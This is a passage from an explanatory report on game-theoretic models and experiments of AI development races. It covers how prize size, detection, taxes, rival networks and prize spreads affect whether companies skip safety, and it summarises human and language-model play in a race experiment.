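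The size of the prize matters only when it is small compared with what teams earn along the way. The comparison uses *B*/*W*, the prize per development step, so a longer race has the same effect as a smaller prize. Detection also matters because, in the model, customers or regulators may find out in any round that a team is unsafe, and the team then earns nothing in that round. The next table applies the paper's general condition to the standard example and shows the risk below which unsafe development takes over.

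| Prize per step, *B*/*W* | No detection | Detection half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 77% |
| 10 | 75% | 69% |
| 1 | 68% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 64% | Never takes over |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, because careful teams can crowd out profitable risks. But they measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs, so their conclusion does not carry over to a technology that could also harm everyone else.

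### What a tax does to imitation

Han and colleagues do not study a tax, so the tax calculations here extend their model. As in the race model, a proportional tax with full deductions multiplies every payoff by 1 − *t* and does not change the thresholds.

The tax does change how readily teams copy each other. A team that compares itself with another adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

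where the payoff difference is the other team's average payoff minus its own, and β is the strength of imitation. If the other team earns 10 more and β is 0.1, the probability is 73 percent. A 50 percent tax halves the difference and lowers the probability to 62 percent. Payoffs affect the population only through this rule, so a tax at rate *t* has exactly the same effect as multiplying β by 1 − *t*.

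Weaker imitation brings the population closer to an even mix of safe and unsafe teams, which is an improvement only if most teams were unsafe before. The table shows this for 100 teams that are either always safe or always unsafe, with no detection, very weak imitation (β = 0.001) and new strategies appearing only rarely.

| Risk of a setback | Unsafe share, no tax | Unsafe share, 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
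| 60% | 88% | 73% |
| 90% | 20% | 33% |

At a β of 0.1, which the paper uses for most of its results, the tax has little effect. When the risk is 60 percent, nearly every team is unsafe with or without a 50 percent tax, and a 99 percent tax would still leave 88 percent unsafe. The small benefit also depends on teams comparing profits in absolute amounts. If they compared percentage differences, a proportional tax would not affect imitation.

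A tax on the final prize alone can move the thresholds. A 90 percent tax on the prize, with the market benefit untaxed, is equivalent to moving down one row in the table of thresholds. In the standard example, this lowers the threshold from 78 to 75 percent without detection and from 77 to 69 percent with detection. The teams' other earnings, and the chance of losing them through detection, don't affect their behavior much until the prize is very small.

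If safety costs are not deductible, a 50 percent tax doubles the cost of safety relative to what a team keeps. In the standard example, this raises the threshold only from 77.5 to 78.4 percent, because the prize is much larger than the cost. In a very long race without detection, however, a safe team facing an unsafe rival earns 1.6 per round and keeps 0.8 after tax, but must pay 1 for safety. Above a tax rate of roughly 45 percent, teams that are always safe lose out no matter how likely a setback is.

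### Teams with different numbers of rivals

In the original model, every team is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, place the teams in networks where a few teams, called hubs, have many rivals and most have only a few. A large technology company that competes in several markets would be a hub.

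Unsafe development becomes less common in networks with hubs, which are teams with many more connections than most. Giving every team the same small number of rivals has almost no effect. In short races, the hubs tend to favor safety when it is better for the teams as a group, and others copy them. When the researchers made some of the hubs permanently safe, unsafe development elsewhere fell sharply in short races. In very long races, making only the largest hub (0.1 percent of the population) permanently safe was usually enough to make everyone safe.

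Hubs are influential because a team's success is measured by its total payoff from all its races. A hub can therefore earn far more than its neighbors, which gives them a reason to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's payoff by its number of rivals, the advantage of the uneven network largely disappeared. A steeply progressive tax on total profits would also shrink the hubs' lead, so it might weaken the influence of large companies, whether careful or reckless.

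These teams have different numbers of rivals but are equally good at building AI. The networks are also computer-generated rather than based on the real industry, so the results are stronger evidence that large companies can set norms than that those norms will be good.

### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short version of the game online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company and raced against one other person. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

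The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, or about one to five pence, and unsafe choices paid more. Players received another £2 for taking part.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The experiment shows how people respond to risk and to each other, but because the prize was 100 units in all three groups, it cannot show whether a smaller prize would make them more careful.

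The researchers also modeled the game as a population that learns by imitation. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, the main version of that model predicts a sudden switch to safety at the highest risk. The table compares the model's predictions with people's choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analyzed | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, observed |
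|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 2% | 56% |

People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent behaved almost the same as those facing 60 percent. The difference in this preregistered comparison was 0.03 standard deviations. The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent made unsafe choices more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. That difference is uncertain because the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum risk. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

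Players who calculated their expected payoffs would have behaved very differently. If both players are always unsafe, each expects 61 units when the maximum risk is 10 percent but 7 when it is 90 percent. If both are always safe, each expects 59. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared, the only equilibrium at 90 percent is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race, which is an advantage because losers cannot suffer a setback.

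To fit the observed choices, the researchers had to lower the strength of imitation from 2 to 0.01 and let players switch strategies at random more often. The model matches people best when payoffs have little influence on its players' choices. This is discouraging for any policy that adjusts payoffs, although people playing for £2 may care less about payoffs than a company's board would.

### Matching a rival and falling behind

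The rival's previous move was a better predictor of people's choices. The odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. In the reanalysis by Pham and colleagues, the rival's previous move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's choices. A separate measure of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict unsafe choices.

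The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing the unsafe one by about 26 percent, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed slightly. The researchers looked for these effects only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they describe the findings as exploratory.

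The result agrees with the race model in which capabilities are public and the runner-up chooses a lower safety level than the leader. But eventual winners in the experiment made unsafe choices 16 percentage points more often than losers, largely because the rules let players advance faster by making unsafe choices.

If companies also match each other's last visible move, a tax on one could affect both. A company that became more careful because of the tax would give its untaxed rival a reason to do the same. The same habit could make the tax useless if the rival couldn't see that caution, or if the rival moved first and was reckless.

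Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game, again with the prize fixed at 100. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Each model's behavior stayed within a narrow range, while people's varied widely. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Language models are therefore poor substitutes both for human players and for the payoff-calculating players assumed in the theory.

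### Contests that varied the prizes

To see how people respond to the gap itself, we have to look at contests unrelated to AI. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) reports one with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student chose a probability distribution for their score, with an average of at most 9. They could play safe and score 9 every time, or accept many low scores for a chance of a very high one. A computer then drew the scores and awarded prizes by rank.

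Five versions of the contest had four players and 400 units in total prizes, including 10 units for last place. They differed only in how the other 390 units were divided among the top three places. The top prize in the first version was 370 units, worth about $28. Each student received the winnings from one of 20 rounds. Risk-taking in the table is the standard deviation of the scores.

| Prizes, from last place to first | Predicted risk-taking | Observed risk-taking |
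|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Students gambled much more when the winner took nearly everything, which supports the premise that a wider gap between prizes encourages risk. Risk-taking fell from the most unequal contest to the least by about four fifths of the amount the theory predicted. Most of the fall came at the first step, when second and third place began to pay more than last. The theory predicted that cutting the top prize from 270 to 190 units and giving the money to the middle places would reduce risk-taking by 2.3 points, but it fell by only 0.5, too little to distinguish from chance. Moderate changes to a prize schedule may therefore affect risk-taking less than the theory predicts.

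In the theory behind the contest, as in the race model, a proportional tax on all the prizes would change nothing. Fang and colleagues note that a progressive tax on the prizes would reduce risk-taking. Their experiment did not include one, but by their formula, a 50 percent tax on winnings above 90 units would lower predicted risk-taking in the second contest in the table from 7.5 to 6.7. In the first contest it would have no effect, because the winner would still get more than the three losers, whose prizes would still be equal.

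Paying the player who comes last can encourage risk-taking. If last place in the second contest paid 30 units instead of 10, predicted risk-taking would rise to 8.5, because a player who gambled and came last would lose less. A government that wanted to use tax revenue to reduce risk-taking in a race with several companies would do better to reward second and third place than last place.

In the student contest, unlike in an AI race, gambling carries no risk of a disaster that hurts everyone, so the theory's predictions depend only on how the prizes compare with each other. With two players, the theory predicts the same amount of gambling for any prize gap above zero, so a tax below 100 percent would not change that amount. The contest therefore cannot show how players would weigh the gap against what they would lose in a disaster.

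Two other studies found similar results. In *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2020), participants could pay to raise either their average performance or its spread, and they spent more on spread when the winner took everything. Those who put in more effort also tended to gamble more, so a prize schedule that discourages one may not encourage the other. Fang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kim, which found that between 2000 and 2008, new money became less concentrated on the top-ranked investment funds and funds took less risk. Much else changed in financial markets during those years, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

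People can also take risks that the prizes do not justify. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was always to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10 percent of participants followed this strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when there were fewer contestants and when the researchers stopped showing them the winners' decisions after each round.

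Hiding the winners' decisions had the effect one would expect if people copy winners who gambled and got lucky. A company that skipped precautions and released a successful product could set a similar example, since its rivals would see the success but not the disaster it risked. A profit tax would make the success less profitable, but it would not help rivals see how much of the success was luck.
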